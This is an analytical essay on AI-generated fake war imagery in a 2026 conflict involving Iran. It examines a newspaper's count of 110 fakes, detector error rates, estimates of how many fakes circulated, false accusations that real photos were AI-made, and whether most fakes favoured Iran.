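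The 96.9% score reflects how closely the video resembles the AI-made material that the detector learned from, not the chance that the video was AI-made. AFP's Tel Aviv clip, which was fake, scored only slightly higher, at 99%. People could tell the two cases apart using the café's own photos, but not using the software. Hagin told Chowdhury that he asks for much stronger proof before calling a video from an official government account AI-generated than he would for a random TikTok clip. This is sensible, because a public visit leaves witnesses and other pictures that can expose a forged official video.

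### A thousand invented candidates

Even a fairly accurate test wrongly flags a noticeable number of clips when most of the material is real. Suppose, for illustration, that reporters collect 1,000 suspicious clips, of which 300 are AI fakes and 700 are real. Their test catches 90% of the fakes (270 clips) and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones (35 clips), so 11.5% of the 305 flagged clips are real. If a list of 110 had the same share of errors, about 13 items on it would be real footage.

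The proportion of flagged clips that are actually fake depends heavily on how many fakes are in the set. With only 50 fakes among the 1,000 clips, the same test would flag 45 fakes and about 48 real clips, so more than half of the flagged clips would be real. Reporters don't pick clips at random, and those who are good at spotting suspicious material raise the share of fakes in the set before any testing.

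Suppose the reporters put the 305 flagged clips through a second check that is just as accurate and errs independently of the first. It would flag 243 of the 270 fakes but only about two of the 35 real clips, so fewer than 1% of the clips still flagged would be real. It would also miss 27 fakes, in addition to the 30 that the first check missed.

Two detectors will probably make some of the same errors, because compression and blur can mislead both. Combining a detector with a search for the original post, or with a comparison to photographs of the real place, makes shared errors much less likely. NewsGuard uses Hive for a first assessment and never relies on a single tool, according to the editor quoted by iAfrica. If the Times worked in a similar way, real footage should make up only a small part of the 110 items it counted as fakes.

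### Real photographs that people called fake

During the same two weeks, people also used what looked like detection evidence to claim that genuine pictures were fake. On 1 March a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran, and Erfan Kouchari photographed the scene for a state-affiliated Iranian outlet. The Guardian and The Telegraph later published the photos. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of them, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and called them "very likely all AI-generated images".

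A forensic heatmap normally marks the parts of a picture that a program has found irregular. Nikos Sarris, a researcher, reviewed the ones on X for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) and found that they didn't pick out anything meaningful. İlke Demir, who runs a company that works on the origins of content, thought that AI had generated the heatmaps, and pointed to a legend that read "Low / High / Map". Kouchari posted the unedited photos next to the edited ones and predicted that it wouldn't help. The best evidence came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position.

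Vakili and Kouchari worked through the same agencies, so the two sources may not have been fully independent. Their photos reached foreign newspapers partly through the French agency Abaca. A set of very likely AI-generated images from another agency, SalamPix, also entered German databases through Abaca. The Decoder reports that Der Spiegel removed several of those images from its Iran coverage. It was reasonable to distrust pictures that came this way, but the heatmaps added no evidence for that distrust.

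Four days before the Times published its count, an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed that one of the paper's photographs showed signs of digital manipulation. The photograph, by Arash Khamooshi, ran on 9 March and showed crowds in Tehran after Iran had named Mojtaba Khamenei as its new supreme leader. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* quotes some of the supposed signs, including a "suspiciously consistent flag density". The account's thread had more than 600,000 views, and well-known conservative commentators spread the claim.

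Part of the account's evidence was an error level analysis, which saves a JPEG image again and maps how much each part changes. A section pasted in from another file may stand out. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons still around the photo, so the map mostly reflected the screenshot's compression. The account also posted a "normal map", which comes from 3D graphics. It shows changes in brightness as coloured relief and can't detect AI. The Times replied that Khamooshi's photo was "a genuine image" and that the analysis "misrepresents standard image compression behavior".

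Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, had helped spread the accusation that a real photo was fake. In April, he posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked Tehran streets and presented it as a photo of the January killing of protesters. Both posts worked against the Iranian government.

Disputes over the Minab school strike involved far more serious evidence. Days after the attack, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. In July, a Fox News reporter asked President Trump about images from the site that showed fragments apparently from American Tomahawk missiles. Trump answered that AI might have made them. Novak (2026) notes in *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI* that there is no evidence for this.

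### Whether counting fakes helps deniers

Alimardani and Rigot argue that AI has made atrocity denial much easier. Governments that wanted to hide killings used to have to control the networks or seize footage. Now that people know how realistic fakes can be, anyone with a social media account can dismiss a real picture as fake. Legal scholars named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018. The accusation only has to hold up long enough to create what Alimardani and Rigot call an "interval of doubt", because many people have already formed an opinion of the event by the time a checker confirms the photo.

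They conclude from this that labelling fakes one by one will always lag behind the production of new ones. They would rather protect the people who record atrocities and attach proof of origin when the picture is taken, using apps such as Proofmode and Tella that store identifying data with the evidence. WITNESS, where Alimardani works, already helps human rights groups confirm that their footage is real before anyone challenges it.

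Alimardani and Rigot's cases show that people cite AI to deny real deaths. They are weaker evidence of how much AI adds, since the article doesn't compare how often such denials succeeded before and after the tools arrived. Alimardani and Rigot trace much of the disbelief in Iran to decades of lying by the state, and an Iranian who distrusts every official photo may not need AI-generated video to doubt what they see. Data that proves a recording's origin can also endanger the person who made it, so they ask for encryption and anonymity as well.

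The article doesn't discuss the Times's count, but the argument is relevant to it. Iran's embassy in Austria had posted an AI-generated image of a child's bloodied backpack and linked it to Minab. Alimardani told PolitiFact that exposing such fakes "now provides ammunition" to people who deny that the bombing happened. A total could be more useful to them than a single debunking. Showing that the backpack image is fake doesn't cast doubt on the graves, but a count of "over 110 fakes" can cast suspicion on any picture, especially without an estimate of how many real pictures were circulating.

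But the count can't have started any of this, because the attacks on Kouchari's photos, the cemetery picture and the Times's own crowd photo all came before 13 March. The accusers relied on invented or misused forensics. Nobody appears to have tested whether reading about the 110 fakes made people more likely to reject real evidence, though it probably adds a little to an already widespread suspicion. Keeping quiet about the fakes would also be risky, because they would keep circulating and would discredit genuine evidence when somebody else exposed them later.

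How a newspaper publishes such a count probably matters more than whether it publishes one. If it gave a full list with the reason for each verdict, a reader who hears that the Minab graves are fake could check whether any reporter had found that, and on what grounds. The dozens of examples in the Times article make this partly possible. Zol FM's summary repeats the number but doesn't identify any of the items.

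## How complete the count was, and whether it was a record

The Times's count of 110 includes only what its reporters found. To estimate how many fakes existed, they would also have needed a way to work out how many they had missed. Any real footage on the list inflates the count, but the missed fakes probably lower it by much more. Thompson and Cardia describe a "torrent" of fakes that had "overrun" social networks, so they are very unlikely to have thought that 110 was most of them.

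### What the reporters were likely to find

The count could include only clips that Thompson and Cardia had noticed. In the opening of their article, they don't explain how they searched, or which platforms and languages they covered.

A viral fake can reach a reporter in many ways, because the platform shows it to more people, politicians repost it and readers send it to newsrooms. Once one fact-checker has debunked it, others can find the verdict with a search and add the fake to their own lists within minutes. At least seven organisations debunked the image of a strike on a painted aircraft outline, so anyone compiling a list would have been unlikely to miss it.

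People find obscure items mainly by looking for them. In *The War of Screens*, the media researcher Gutiérrez Cortés describes a TikTok video his team found while monitoring the first week of the war. It supposedly showed an Iranian attack on an American base in Djibouti, but the explosion had happened in Port Sudan in May 2025. People had shared it only about 1,700 times. This was miscaptioned footage, but there must have been AI fakes with audiences as small or smaller.

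The Times list probably covers the first week of the war better than the second. A fake from 1 March had almost two weeks to attract attention before the Times published, while one from 12 March had a day.

Fact-checkers also focus much more on some platforms than on others. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 943 claims on all topics that 40 organisations checked in March. It ties 236 of them to a single platform, including 130 to X, 83 to Facebook and only 10 to TikTok. Telegram and WhatsApp don't appear in the breakdown. The gap between X and TikTok is probably due to fact-checkers spending more time on X and finding it easier to search, as X is unlikely to have carried 13 times as many false claims. Reporters can't search private chats, so a fake that circulated only there was very unlikely to reach the Times's list.

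A video of an explosion can spread from Persian posts to English ones with only a new caption, so an English-speaking reporter has a fair chance of seeing it. A fake in which somebody talks is more likely to stay in its own language. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* describes fake videos, several of them shared by accounts based in Pakistan, in which India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and other Indian officials appeared to support Israel and blame Iran. The New York Times could easily have missed all of these videos.

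Persian-language fakes are the most obvious ones the count could have missed. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* describes a 72-second video on Netanyahu's official account in which he seems to call on Iranians, in Persian, to overthrow their government. He doesn't speak Persian, and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that AI had generated the voice. Someone searching for invented explosions would probably miss this video, or might not count it. Gutiérrez Cortés argues that newsrooms need to monitor Persian as well as their own language, and track how each item changes as it passes between them.

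### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching more. The share of marked fish in the later catch is roughly the share of the whole population they marked. The same reasoning works for fakes if two teams make lists independently.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a newspaper lists 110 fakes, a fact-checking group lists 60, and 20 fakes are on both lists. The newspaper has found 20 of the group's 60 fakes, or one third. If it also found one third of all the fakes in circulation, the total is three times 110:

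110 × 60 / 20 = 330

Together the lists contain 150 different fakes, so both teams would have missed about 180. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the size of the overlap depends partly on luck. With lists this short, the usual 95% range for the total would run from roughly 220 to 420.

The assumption most likely to fail is independence, which means that a fake found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the other team. If both teams draw on the same viral posts, they will find many of the same fakes, and the large overlap will make it look as if they have found nearly everything.

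This error can be very large. Suppose there were 2,500 fakes and only 50 went viral. The newspaper finds 40 viral fakes and 70 obscure ones, and the group finds 25 viral and 35 obscure, so their lists again have 110 and 60 items. About 20 viral fakes will be on both lists (40 × 25 / 50), but only about one obscure fake will be (70 × 35 / 2,450). The overlap is about 21, almost the same as before, so the formula gives 314 instead of 2,500.

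The estimate is also too low if the newspaper finds some of its items by reading the group's debunkings. It is too high if one team works mainly in Persian and the other in English, because they will share few items even when each has covered its own language well. The overlap also shrinks, raising the estimate, if nobody recognises a cropped video on one list as the same video on the other, or if each team separately mistakes real footage for fake.

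Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for this war, and the obvious lists to compare with the Times's are poorly suited to making one. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that the British charity Full Fact identified at least 20 false or misleading images and videos, and warned that they were only a fraction of what was circulating. But these were "widely shared" examples, which the Times was also likely to find, and they include old footage as well as AI fakes. Cyabra's 37,000 pieces of content are also unsuitable because they aren't unique items.

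A better comparison would start from fakes that were not chosen for being famous. X lets its users write Community Notes, short corrections to posts they consider misleading, and publishes all of them as data. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) used these notes partly because they cover falsehoods that professional fact-checkers might overlook. A researcher could draw a random sample of notes about AI-made war clips, confirm each verdict, and see what share of the clips the Times had found. The sample would still miss any fake that had no note.

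### How much of the false material AI made

Even without a total, the work of fact-checkers gives a rough idea of how common AI fakes were compared with other falsehoods about the war. The EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) surveys its network of fact-checking organisations every month. According to its *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran…* (2026), 34 of them published 1,690 articles in March 2026. Of these, 665 (39%) were about the war, and 338 (20%) dealt with AI-made or AI-altered content on any topic.

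EDMO doesn't report how many of the 665 war articles were also among the 338 AI articles. If all 338 had been about the war, they would have made up 51% of the war articles. The true share must be lower, because EDMO also describes AI fakes about the election campaigns in Hungary and Slovenia.

February's figures allow a rough estimate of how much lower. The war began on the last day of that month, so nearly all of February's AI articles must have been about something else. EDMO's *La désinformation utilise les JO d'hiver pour diffuser des fausses nouvelles anti-ukrainiennes* (2026) counts 211 AI articles out of 1,253, or 17%. If fact-checkers also wrote 211 AI articles on other topics in March, the remaining 127 were about the war and made up about 19% of the war articles.

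The war also took up time that fact-checkers would have spent on other topics, and articles on everything else fell to 1,025. If 17% of those still involved AI, that is about 173 articles, which leaves 165 AI articles about the war, or 25% of the war articles. Both figures are guesses, and they would be lower if there were more AI fakes than usual about the Hungarian election. But they suggest that AI was involved in roughly a fifth or a quarter of the war falsehoods that these organisations checked. At 19%, the war articles would have involved AI slightly less often than the articles on other topics.

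Fact-checks are not a representative sample of what people see, because editors choose claims that are popular, harmful or possible to settle, and several may choose the same one. A widely watched video may count no more than one that hardly anyone saw. If fact-checkers find AI fakes especially newsworthy, those fakes will make up a larger share of their articles than of the false material online.

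The Quint arrived at a much higher figure. On the 26th day of the war, its fact-checking desk reviewed its work so far and found that nearly half of the claims it had checked came with AI-made pictures or video. This may reflect what circulated in India, or what the desk chose to check. The desk's staff also noticed fewer old and unrelated clips than when they covered the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

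The groups may disagree partly because they calculate AI's share from different totals. Including false claims that consist only of text makes the share look smaller. In ImageWhisperer's sample for March, AI was involved in 313 of the 943 claims, or 33%. Without the 201 claims that were only invented text, the share could be as high as 42%.

Across all topics, ImageWhisperer lists 327 cases of old or out-of-context media, against 238 AI-made images, AI-made videos and deepfakes (videos that imitate a real person). Old or out-of-context media may also have been more common than AI fakes in the war, since Gutiérrez Cortés names recycled footage, false locations and AI as the three main techniques of the first week. ImageWhisperer's categories are approximate because Google's Gemini sorted the claims, and the sample over-represents fact-checks in English.

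The same data suggest that including or excluding AI-enhanced photos would make little difference to the Times's total. Gemini classed only six of the 313 AI cases as enhanced photos and another 26 as pictures partly edited with AI. At the same rates, a list of 110 would include about two enhanced photos and nine partly edited ones.

### The comparison with June 2025

The twelve-day war between Israel and Iran is the most useful comparison, because it involved the same two enemies and took place only eight months earlier. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) says in its full title that AI-generated content led "the charge of false news" for the first time. According to EDMO's fact-checkers, AI videos of the war were the most widely circulated false story in the EU that month. EDMO did not claim that most of the false content was AI-made.

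An Israel Internet Association study, reported by the Jerusalem Post, analysed 592 fact-checks of the June 2025 war by 50 organisations in 17 languages. More than 70% of the false content was real material with a false time, place or framing, and about a fifth was AI-made. According to Iran International's *Disinformation during June war favored Tehran, Israeli think tank says* (2025), the most active organisations included Misbar in Jordan, Newschecker in India and Teyit in Turkey, so the study was not limited to Western newsrooms. BOOM (2025) found recycled or misattributed video in 75% of its 32 fact-checks on the war. It also published 15 fact-checks on AI that month, of which nearly half, probably about seven, were connected to the war.

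| Who counted | War | Fact-checks of the war | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel Internet Association | June 2025 | 592 | about 20% |
| BOOM | June 2025 | 32 | about 22%, inferred |
| EDMO | March 2026 | 665 | at most 51%, perhaps 19–25% |
| The Quint | First 26 days, 2026 | not stated | nearly 50% |

The Indian figures suggest that AI's share doubled between the wars, while the larger international collections suggest that it barely changed. Neither comparison is very good, because each compares counts by different organisations. But the estimate for Europe is a reason to doubt that AI fakes had replaced miscaptioned footage by March.

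The number of AI fakes probably rose. EDMO's members published 212 articles on the war in June 2025 and 665 in March 2026. If a fifth of the earlier articles involved AI, as in the Israel Internet Association's study, that would be about 42, compared with between 127 and 165 in March. The June articles covered 18 days, from Israel's first strikes on 13 June to the end of the month, and the March articles covered 31, so the number of AI articles per day would have roughly doubled.

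NewsGuard, by contrast, recorded false claims at about the same rate in both wars. *Iranian State-Affiliated False Claims Tracker* (Sadeghi, Howard and Lin, 2025) listed 26 by the fourteenth day after the June 2025 war began, or just under two a day. The Quint reports that NewsGuard recorded 50 in the first 25 days of the 2026 war, or two a day. The rates may be similar because a small team can investigate and write up only so many claims. NewsGuard also counts claims rather than individual fakes, so several fakes of the same burning ship add only one to its total.

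In *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026) counted 151 false claims by 28 August. They found that the claims had shifted from misrepresented photos and videos towards AI-made pictures. If the shift was gradual, the Times did its count while misrepresented photos and videos were still a relatively large share of the false material.

### The claim of a record

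On 4 March, the fifth day of the war, Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify wrote that the conflict "might have already broken the record" for viral AI images and videos in a war. He was well placed to judge, as he was compiling daily threads of false footage from the war, and BBC Verify had also tracked AI fakes during the June 2025 war. But he didn't give a number for either war. His claim is also narrower than Jones's similar impression, because it covers only wars and only items that went viral.

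People had used similar language about earlier wars. PolitiFact reported that in June 2025 Emmanuelle Saliba, an investigator at a digital forensics company, called that month's conflict the "first time we've seen generative AI be used at scale". In 2023 the Times described the propaganda at the start of the Gaza war as "larger than anything seen before". All of these claims may have been true, since each war could have exceeded the last.

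EDMO's figures allow a partial test. In March, before the month's figures were available, EDMO's *AI and more shaping Gulf war perceptions in Europe* (2026) called the wave of AI videos an "unprecedented flood". The figures published in April showed that AI's share of all fact-checks had risen three percentage points from February to 20%, which only equalled the record from January 2026, before the war. That share covers every topic, so it doesn't contradict Sardarizadeh, but it does suggest that AI fakes were already very common when the war started.

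ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers 1 to 15 March, suggests that AI's share of the sampled claims fell from about 35% in the previous period to 31%. The sample grew by 38%, to 504 claims, while the number involving AI grew by only 19%, to 154. A likely reason is that the war also produced a lot of miscaptioned footage and false text, though the sample size depends partly on what the search terms catch.

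Forgers had fewer options in earlier wars. Good custom-made AI video "wasn't readily available" when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Dale writes. AI fakes existed by the start of the war between Israel and Hamas in 2023, but Brookings, a think tank in Washington, describes them as a small fraction of the misleading claims and recycled pictures. By then, reliable information already arrived more slowly than people wanted it, X already paid users for posts that drew large audiences, and platforms had already cut back on moderation. These conditions therefore can't by themselves explain why AI fakes became so much more common by 2026. The most obvious change is that the tools became better and cheaper.

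Another possible cause is a shortage of real pictures. EDMO suggested this explanation for June 2025, when Israel had asked people not to share images of places missiles had hit. The shortage was more severe in 2026, so it may have added to the effect of the tools.

Brookings also measured the rise over time with a single method, searching X's Community Notes for 29 terms connected with AI. At the time of the 2024 US election, 1.5% of notes contained one of these terms. By spring 2026 the share was around 7 or 8%, the highest since generative AI became widely available. Users had written more than 5,000 such notes since the war began.

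These are counts of notes rather than fakes. Dozens of people can write notes about the same video, and some will wrongly call real footage AI-made. The search terms include "bot" and "palm" (PaLM is an older Google model), so a note about automated accounts may count too. This problem also affects the 2024 figure, so it probably doesn't explain a fivefold rise. But the notes cover all topics, and Brookings describes the war as part of a broader increase, with surges after the Bondi Beach attack in Australia and the violence involving immigration agents in Minnesota.

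Sardarizadeh was probably right that the number of viral AI fakes was a record. The war was longer than the one in June 2025 and spread to more countries, and more people had access to good video generators. For the same reasons, the next large war will probably break the record again. The evidence that AI fakes were a record share of the false material is much weaker.

No published count appears to apply one method to the AI fakes of several wars. The Times counted only those from this war, and more reporters or longer hours would have produced a larger number. Borenstein and Warren's team came fairly close to a count across wars by having an AI model sort 26,979 posts by how the image misleads. The posts date from January 2021 to January 2026, a period that includes the invasion of Ukraine, the Gaza war and the twelve-day war. Human checkers accepted about 79% of the model's labels in a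 sample. Posts about conflict used real images from the wrong place, time or event more often than chance would predict.

But Borenstein and colleagues pool all the conflicts, leave out video and stop a month before the 2026 war. They designed their system to work on new notes, so someone could run it on the notes from each war separately and compare the number of AI-generated images. The comparison would cover only still images on X that a user had corrected.

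## Which side the fakes served

Thompson and Cardia cited Cyabra for the finding that most AI videos of the war pushed pro-Iranian views. Cyabra almost certainly based this finding on its own material. Its report on the war came out on 9 March and covered content up to 7 March, so it can't have classified the Times's list, which was published on 13 March and described as covering the past two weeks. The finding is also about videos, while the Times's 110 items include still images.

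### What makes a fake pro-Iranian

A fake is pro-Iranian if its message would help the Iranian government's case with people who believe it, regardless of who made it. The "Vids Booster" page labelled its video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv as AI-generated, and its name suggests that the owner mainly wanted views. The clip still favoured Iran once other people reposted it as real. Iranian operators can also post things that have nothing to do with Iran. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* reports that Cyabra found an Iranian network of fake accounts in Britain that had been supporting Scottish independence and attacking Brexit. The network stopped posting for sixteen days after the strikes on Iran in June 2025, then returned with openly pro-Iranian messages.

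Alimardani told PolitiFact that the government's war narrative depends on an "oppressed yet militarily victorious" nation. A definition of pro-Iranian fakes based on that narrative is wider than the simplest one, which would count only fakes that make Iran look strong. It also includes the AI-generated backpack that Iran's embassy linked to the Minab school, which shows a dead child's belongings, and the Times's examples of Iranians mourning their dead.

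Fakes that make the war look bad for Americans are harder to classify. A fake video of a child crying for a parent killed while serving in the US military helps Iran if it turns American viewers against the war. But somebody who opposes the war could share the same video without wanting Iran to win. Counting it as pro-Iranian in effect is probably best, though labelling it "anti-war" would also be reasonable.

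Some fakes about the war serve neither side. EDMO describes AI-generated TikTok videos in which Ukrainian soldiers complain that their country has sent "300 troops" to the Persian Gulf. The message is about Ukraine, and EDMO's Belgian and Dutch partners attribute the campaign to Russian propaganda. The fake videos of Narendra Modi supporting Israel were similarly aimed at Indian politics. A researcher who must label every fake pro-Iranian or pro-American will misclassify these videos.

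Which side a fake serves can depend as much on its caption as on the picture. A fake of the Burj Khalifa in flames is pro-Iranian under a caption that celebrates Iran's reach, but it works against Iran under one that condemns an attack on civilians. People can post a picture of Khamenei's body under rubble to celebrate a successful strike or to honour a martyr. Posts are easier to sort by side than unique items are, because one video can appear in posts that support opposite sides. Anyone sorting the Times's 110 items would need a rule, such as going by each item's most common caption.

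### Cyabra's report of 9 March

Cyabra studied X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 28 February to 7 March and counted over 37,000 "content units promoting Iran's narrative in the war". The figure includes posts and other content, and is not a count of distinct videos. Cyabra grouped the material under three narratives.

One theme of the fakes was that Iran was successfully striking targets across the region. AI-generated videos showed attacks on Israeli cities, Saudi oil refineries, American aircraft carriers and the Burj Khalifa. In several of the Dubai videos, someone who looks like a Western vlogger films the destruction. Much of the material about American carriers was in Spanish, which Cyabra took as a sign that somebody wanted to reach people in Latin America.

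Other fakes portrayed Iran as having a powerful army with highly advanced technology. Accounts posted AI images of an Iranian stealth bomber that closely resembled the American B-2, which had reportedly bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Videos showed vast underground bases, or women in Iranian uniform presented as elite intelligence officers.

The remaining narrative was that Iran had tricked its enemies into bombing decoys. On 1 March, the US military's Central Command released footage of strikes on Iranian warplanes parked on a tarmac. Accounts then posted videos of Iranian personnel painting the outlines of aircraft on the ground, implying that the Americans had bombed paintings instead of planes. Cyabra notes that this story played down Iran's losses and made the United States and Israel look foolish. The widely debunked picture of a strike on a painted aircraft fit the same narrative.

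All three narratives are about strength or cleverness, not Iranian suffering. Cyabra found that the accounts repeatedly used the hashtag #prayforiran, so its collection may include some posts about victims. But a fake like the backpack doesn't fit any of the three narratives. If Cyabra searched mainly for claims of Iranian strength, it probably missed some pro-Iranian fakes.

### A company that sells detection

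Cyabra is an Israeli company founded in 2017 by Dan Brahmy, Yossef Daar and Ido Shraga, all veterans of Israeli military intelligence units, according to Globes' *Disinformation detection co Cyabra agrees Nasdaq SPAC merger*. It became well known when Elon Musk hired it to estimate how many Twitter accounts were bots before he bought the platform. Mike Pompeo, a former CIA director and US secretary of state, sits on its board.

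Cyabra's customers are governments and large companies that worry about online manipulation. It tells investors it has a multi-year contract with an intelligence agency in the Asia-Pacific region. Salivio (2026) reported in *Cyabra appoints Joe Hayon as President in funding push* that in December the company had an agreement to raise up to $45 million and planned to seek more work from the US government. The funding deal still depended on shareholder approval and on Cyabra fixing problems with its Nasdaq listing.

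The report on Iran came at a useful time for Cyabra, less than three weeks before its shares began trading on Nasdaq, and Globes' *Cyabra tumbles following Nasdaq debut* (2026) mentioned the finding. Cyabra sells protection against influence campaigns, so it has a reason to look for large ones and to describe them in alarming terms. It rated this one "High Risk". As an Israeli firm that wants American government contracts, it also has little commercial reason to investigate fakes that favour Israel or the United States.

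None of this shows that Cyabra invented or miscounted anything. Its report links to many of the videos, so others can watch them. Fact-checkers with no stake in the company debunked fakes of the same scenes, including the burning Burj Khalifa and the stricken aircraft carrier. Cyabra's interest matters most for what outsiders can't check, such as which search terms it used and what it left out. The search terms also determine whether its data can support the word "most".

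### The missing half of the comparison

The claim that most AI videos of the war were pro-Iranian depends on four premises:

1. Cyabra gathered AI videos of the war without favouring one side.
2. AI had made or altered the videos it gathered.
3. Cyabra judged their messages correctly.
4. More than half of them were pro-Iranian.

To apply the conclusion to the Times's list, one would also have to assume that the 110 items resemble Cyabra's collection.

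Cyabra's published report doesn't support the premise that it gathered content even-handedly. Cyabra describes a pro-Iranian campaign, and its total covers only content selected because it promotes Iran's narrative. To show that most AI videos were pro-Iranian, Cyabra would also need to know how many favoured Israel or the United States, and how many favoured neither side.

Cyabra's report gives no figure for AI-made units outside the 37,000 pro-Iranian units, so it doesn't show that most AI-made units were pro-Iranian. Even if all 37,000 were AI-made, the pro-Iranian share would be 79% if 10,000 other AI-made units were circulating and 43% if there were 50,000.

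Cyabra's later work has the same gap. *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content to Manufacture the Illusion of American Military*, published on 29 March 2026, examines 47 inauthentic accounts that posted AI videos of military funerals, distressed American soldiers and grieving families. Cyabra's overview, *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, refers to two investigations for the period up to 23 March, and both cover only pro-Iranian or anti-American material. Cyabra may have given the Times an unpublished breakdown that included both sides, in which case readers can't check how it drew the sample.

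The premise about AI is also uncertain, because Cyabra describes its main figure in different ways. The summary of the March report calls the 37,000 "AI-generated or manipulated narratives". The next page calls them content units that promote Iran's narrative, which could include ordinary written posts. The later overview describes them as posts that inauthentic accounts generated and amplified. These descriptions overlap but don't cover exactly the same material. Some of the videos are clearly AI-made, as their captions appear to contain the instructions typed into the generator, but the number of AI videos in the collection could still be far below 37,000.

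Even with a fair sample, the answer could depend on whether one counts posts or distinct videos. If four of ten AI videos were pro-Iranian and appeared in 200 posts each, while the other six favoured Israel and appeared in 20 posts each, then 87% of the posts (800 of 920) would be pro-Iranian, but only 40% of the videos would be. Cyabra reports that numerous accounts reused the same videos, so a majority of its content units might not be a majority of unique items, which are what the Times counted.

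The least doubtful premise is probably that each message was matched to the side it favours. Few people would dispute that a video of Iranian missiles destroying an American carrier favours Iran. Difficult cases, such as the grieving families, make up a larger share of Cyabra's second study than of its first.

### Fakes that favoured Israel and the United States

Some fakes favoured Israel and the United States, and some of these spread widely. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) lists the four false stories that, according to its fact-checkers, spread most widely in the EU during March. One is AI-generated or misleading content in favour of Iran, such as pictures of destroyed American bases. Another is similar content in favour of Israel and the United States, including content showing attacks on Iranian military installations and Iranian officials fleeing in women's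 clothes. The other two are the rumour that Netanyahu was dead and false images of the Minab school attack.

EDMO doesn't report how common each of these stories was, so its list could include both pro-Iranian and pro-Israeli fakes even if the pro-Iranian ones were ten times as common. Each entry also combines AI-made and merely misleading material. But the list does show that pro-Israeli and pro-American fakes were more than isolated cases in Europe. Forgers also used AI to fabricate evidence that leaders on each side, Netanyahu and Mojtaba Khamenei, were dead or badly hurt.

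AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026), from the fifth day of the war, similarly describes supporters of both sides flooding social media with falsehoods. These included old footage and video game clips as well as AI-generated content, and AFP doesn't give the kind of breakdown needed to support Cyabra's claim.

The examples in Dale's CNN article allow a very rough check on Cyabra's finding, because he wasn't looking for one side's propaganda. Of eight fakes he described, five favour Iran: the missiles falling on Tel Aviv, the panic at the airport, the captured American soldiers, the plane paraded through Tehran and the burning base in Iraq. The compilation of Iranian military sites blowing up favours the United States and Israel. The convoy of American troops in Iran and Khamenei's body could serve either side. Eight hand-picked examples can't establish a share, but they lean in the direction Cyabra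 reported.

Pro-Israeli fakes may also be easier to miss. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that during the June 2025 war, supporters of Israel shared AI-generated videos of pro-Israel protests in Tehran, while supporters of Iran shared AI-generated scenes of missile strikes on Tel Aviv. Someone searching for explosions would miss the protest videos.

A video of an explosion at the gate of Tehran's Evin Prison from the same war was even harder to recognise as fake. Israel had struck the prison, and the clip looked like grainy black-and-white security footage. It reached social media within minutes of the strike, according to CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say*. Experts later pointed to an incorrect sign above the door and oddities in the blast, but Sky News and the BBC had already shared it. A dull fake of a real event is much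 less likely to reach a list of fakes than a spectacular video of something that never happened. If pro-Israeli forgers made more clips of that kind in 2026, the known examples would exaggerate the pro-Iranian share, but one prison video isn't enough to show that they did.

The definition of an AI fake has a similar effect. EDMO's examples of what each side's supporters shared include AI content that exaggerated the success of Iran's retaliation and, from pro-Israeli accounts, AI content that mocked Iran's army and leaders. Mockery often doesn't pretend to be footage, so much of it would fall outside a count of fakes. The White House's clips of films and real strikes fall outside it for the same reason. Pro-Iranian accounts also produced plenty of mockery, including the Lego-style cartoons. But if a larger share of the pro-Israeli and pro-American material was openly a joke, pro-Iranian content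 could make up most AI fakes without making up most AI propaganda.

Iran International reported in a headline that disinformation in the June 2025 war had "favored Tehran". The headline was based on an Israel Internet Association study that used a much wider collection than Cyabra's, but the association, like Cyabra, is Israeli, and most of the falsehoods didn't involve AI. The study makes a pro-Iranian lean in 2026 more believable but doesn't measure it.

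### Why Iranian victories were a popular subject

Jones, who teaches at Northwestern University's campus in Qatar, told Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran*, that the purpose of exaggerating Iran's successes was "arguably to add to pressure on Gulf states", which might then push for de-escalation. A Gulf government has more reason to ask Washington to stop fighting if its citizens believe that Dubai is burning. This motive fits the many fakes of Gulf landmarks, though it explains only the fakes whose makers had such a plan.

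Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* makes a related argument based on Iran's military weakness. Iran could not match the combined conventional forces of the United States and Israel, so it had more to gain from appearing stronger than it was. It also needed to outlast the American public's patience. Trump had promised voters an end to "forever wars", and pictures of heavy American losses could make his supporters doubt the war.

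The stronger side had less need to fake victories because it could show real ones. Central Command had its own footage of Iranian warplanes being hit and could choose the clearest shots. Iran had far fewer successes to film, and it had cut its citizens off from the internet.

Profit could also explain the pro-Iranian fakes. EDMO notes that many accounts post AI videos of the war to earn money from the platforms, which reward shocking content. To get views, these accounts need dramatic scenes that viewers recognise but haven't already seen. A destroyed Tel Aviv or a sinking American carrier is ideal, because neither happened and both would be enormous news. A forger with no political views could therefore make mostly pro-Iranian fakes.

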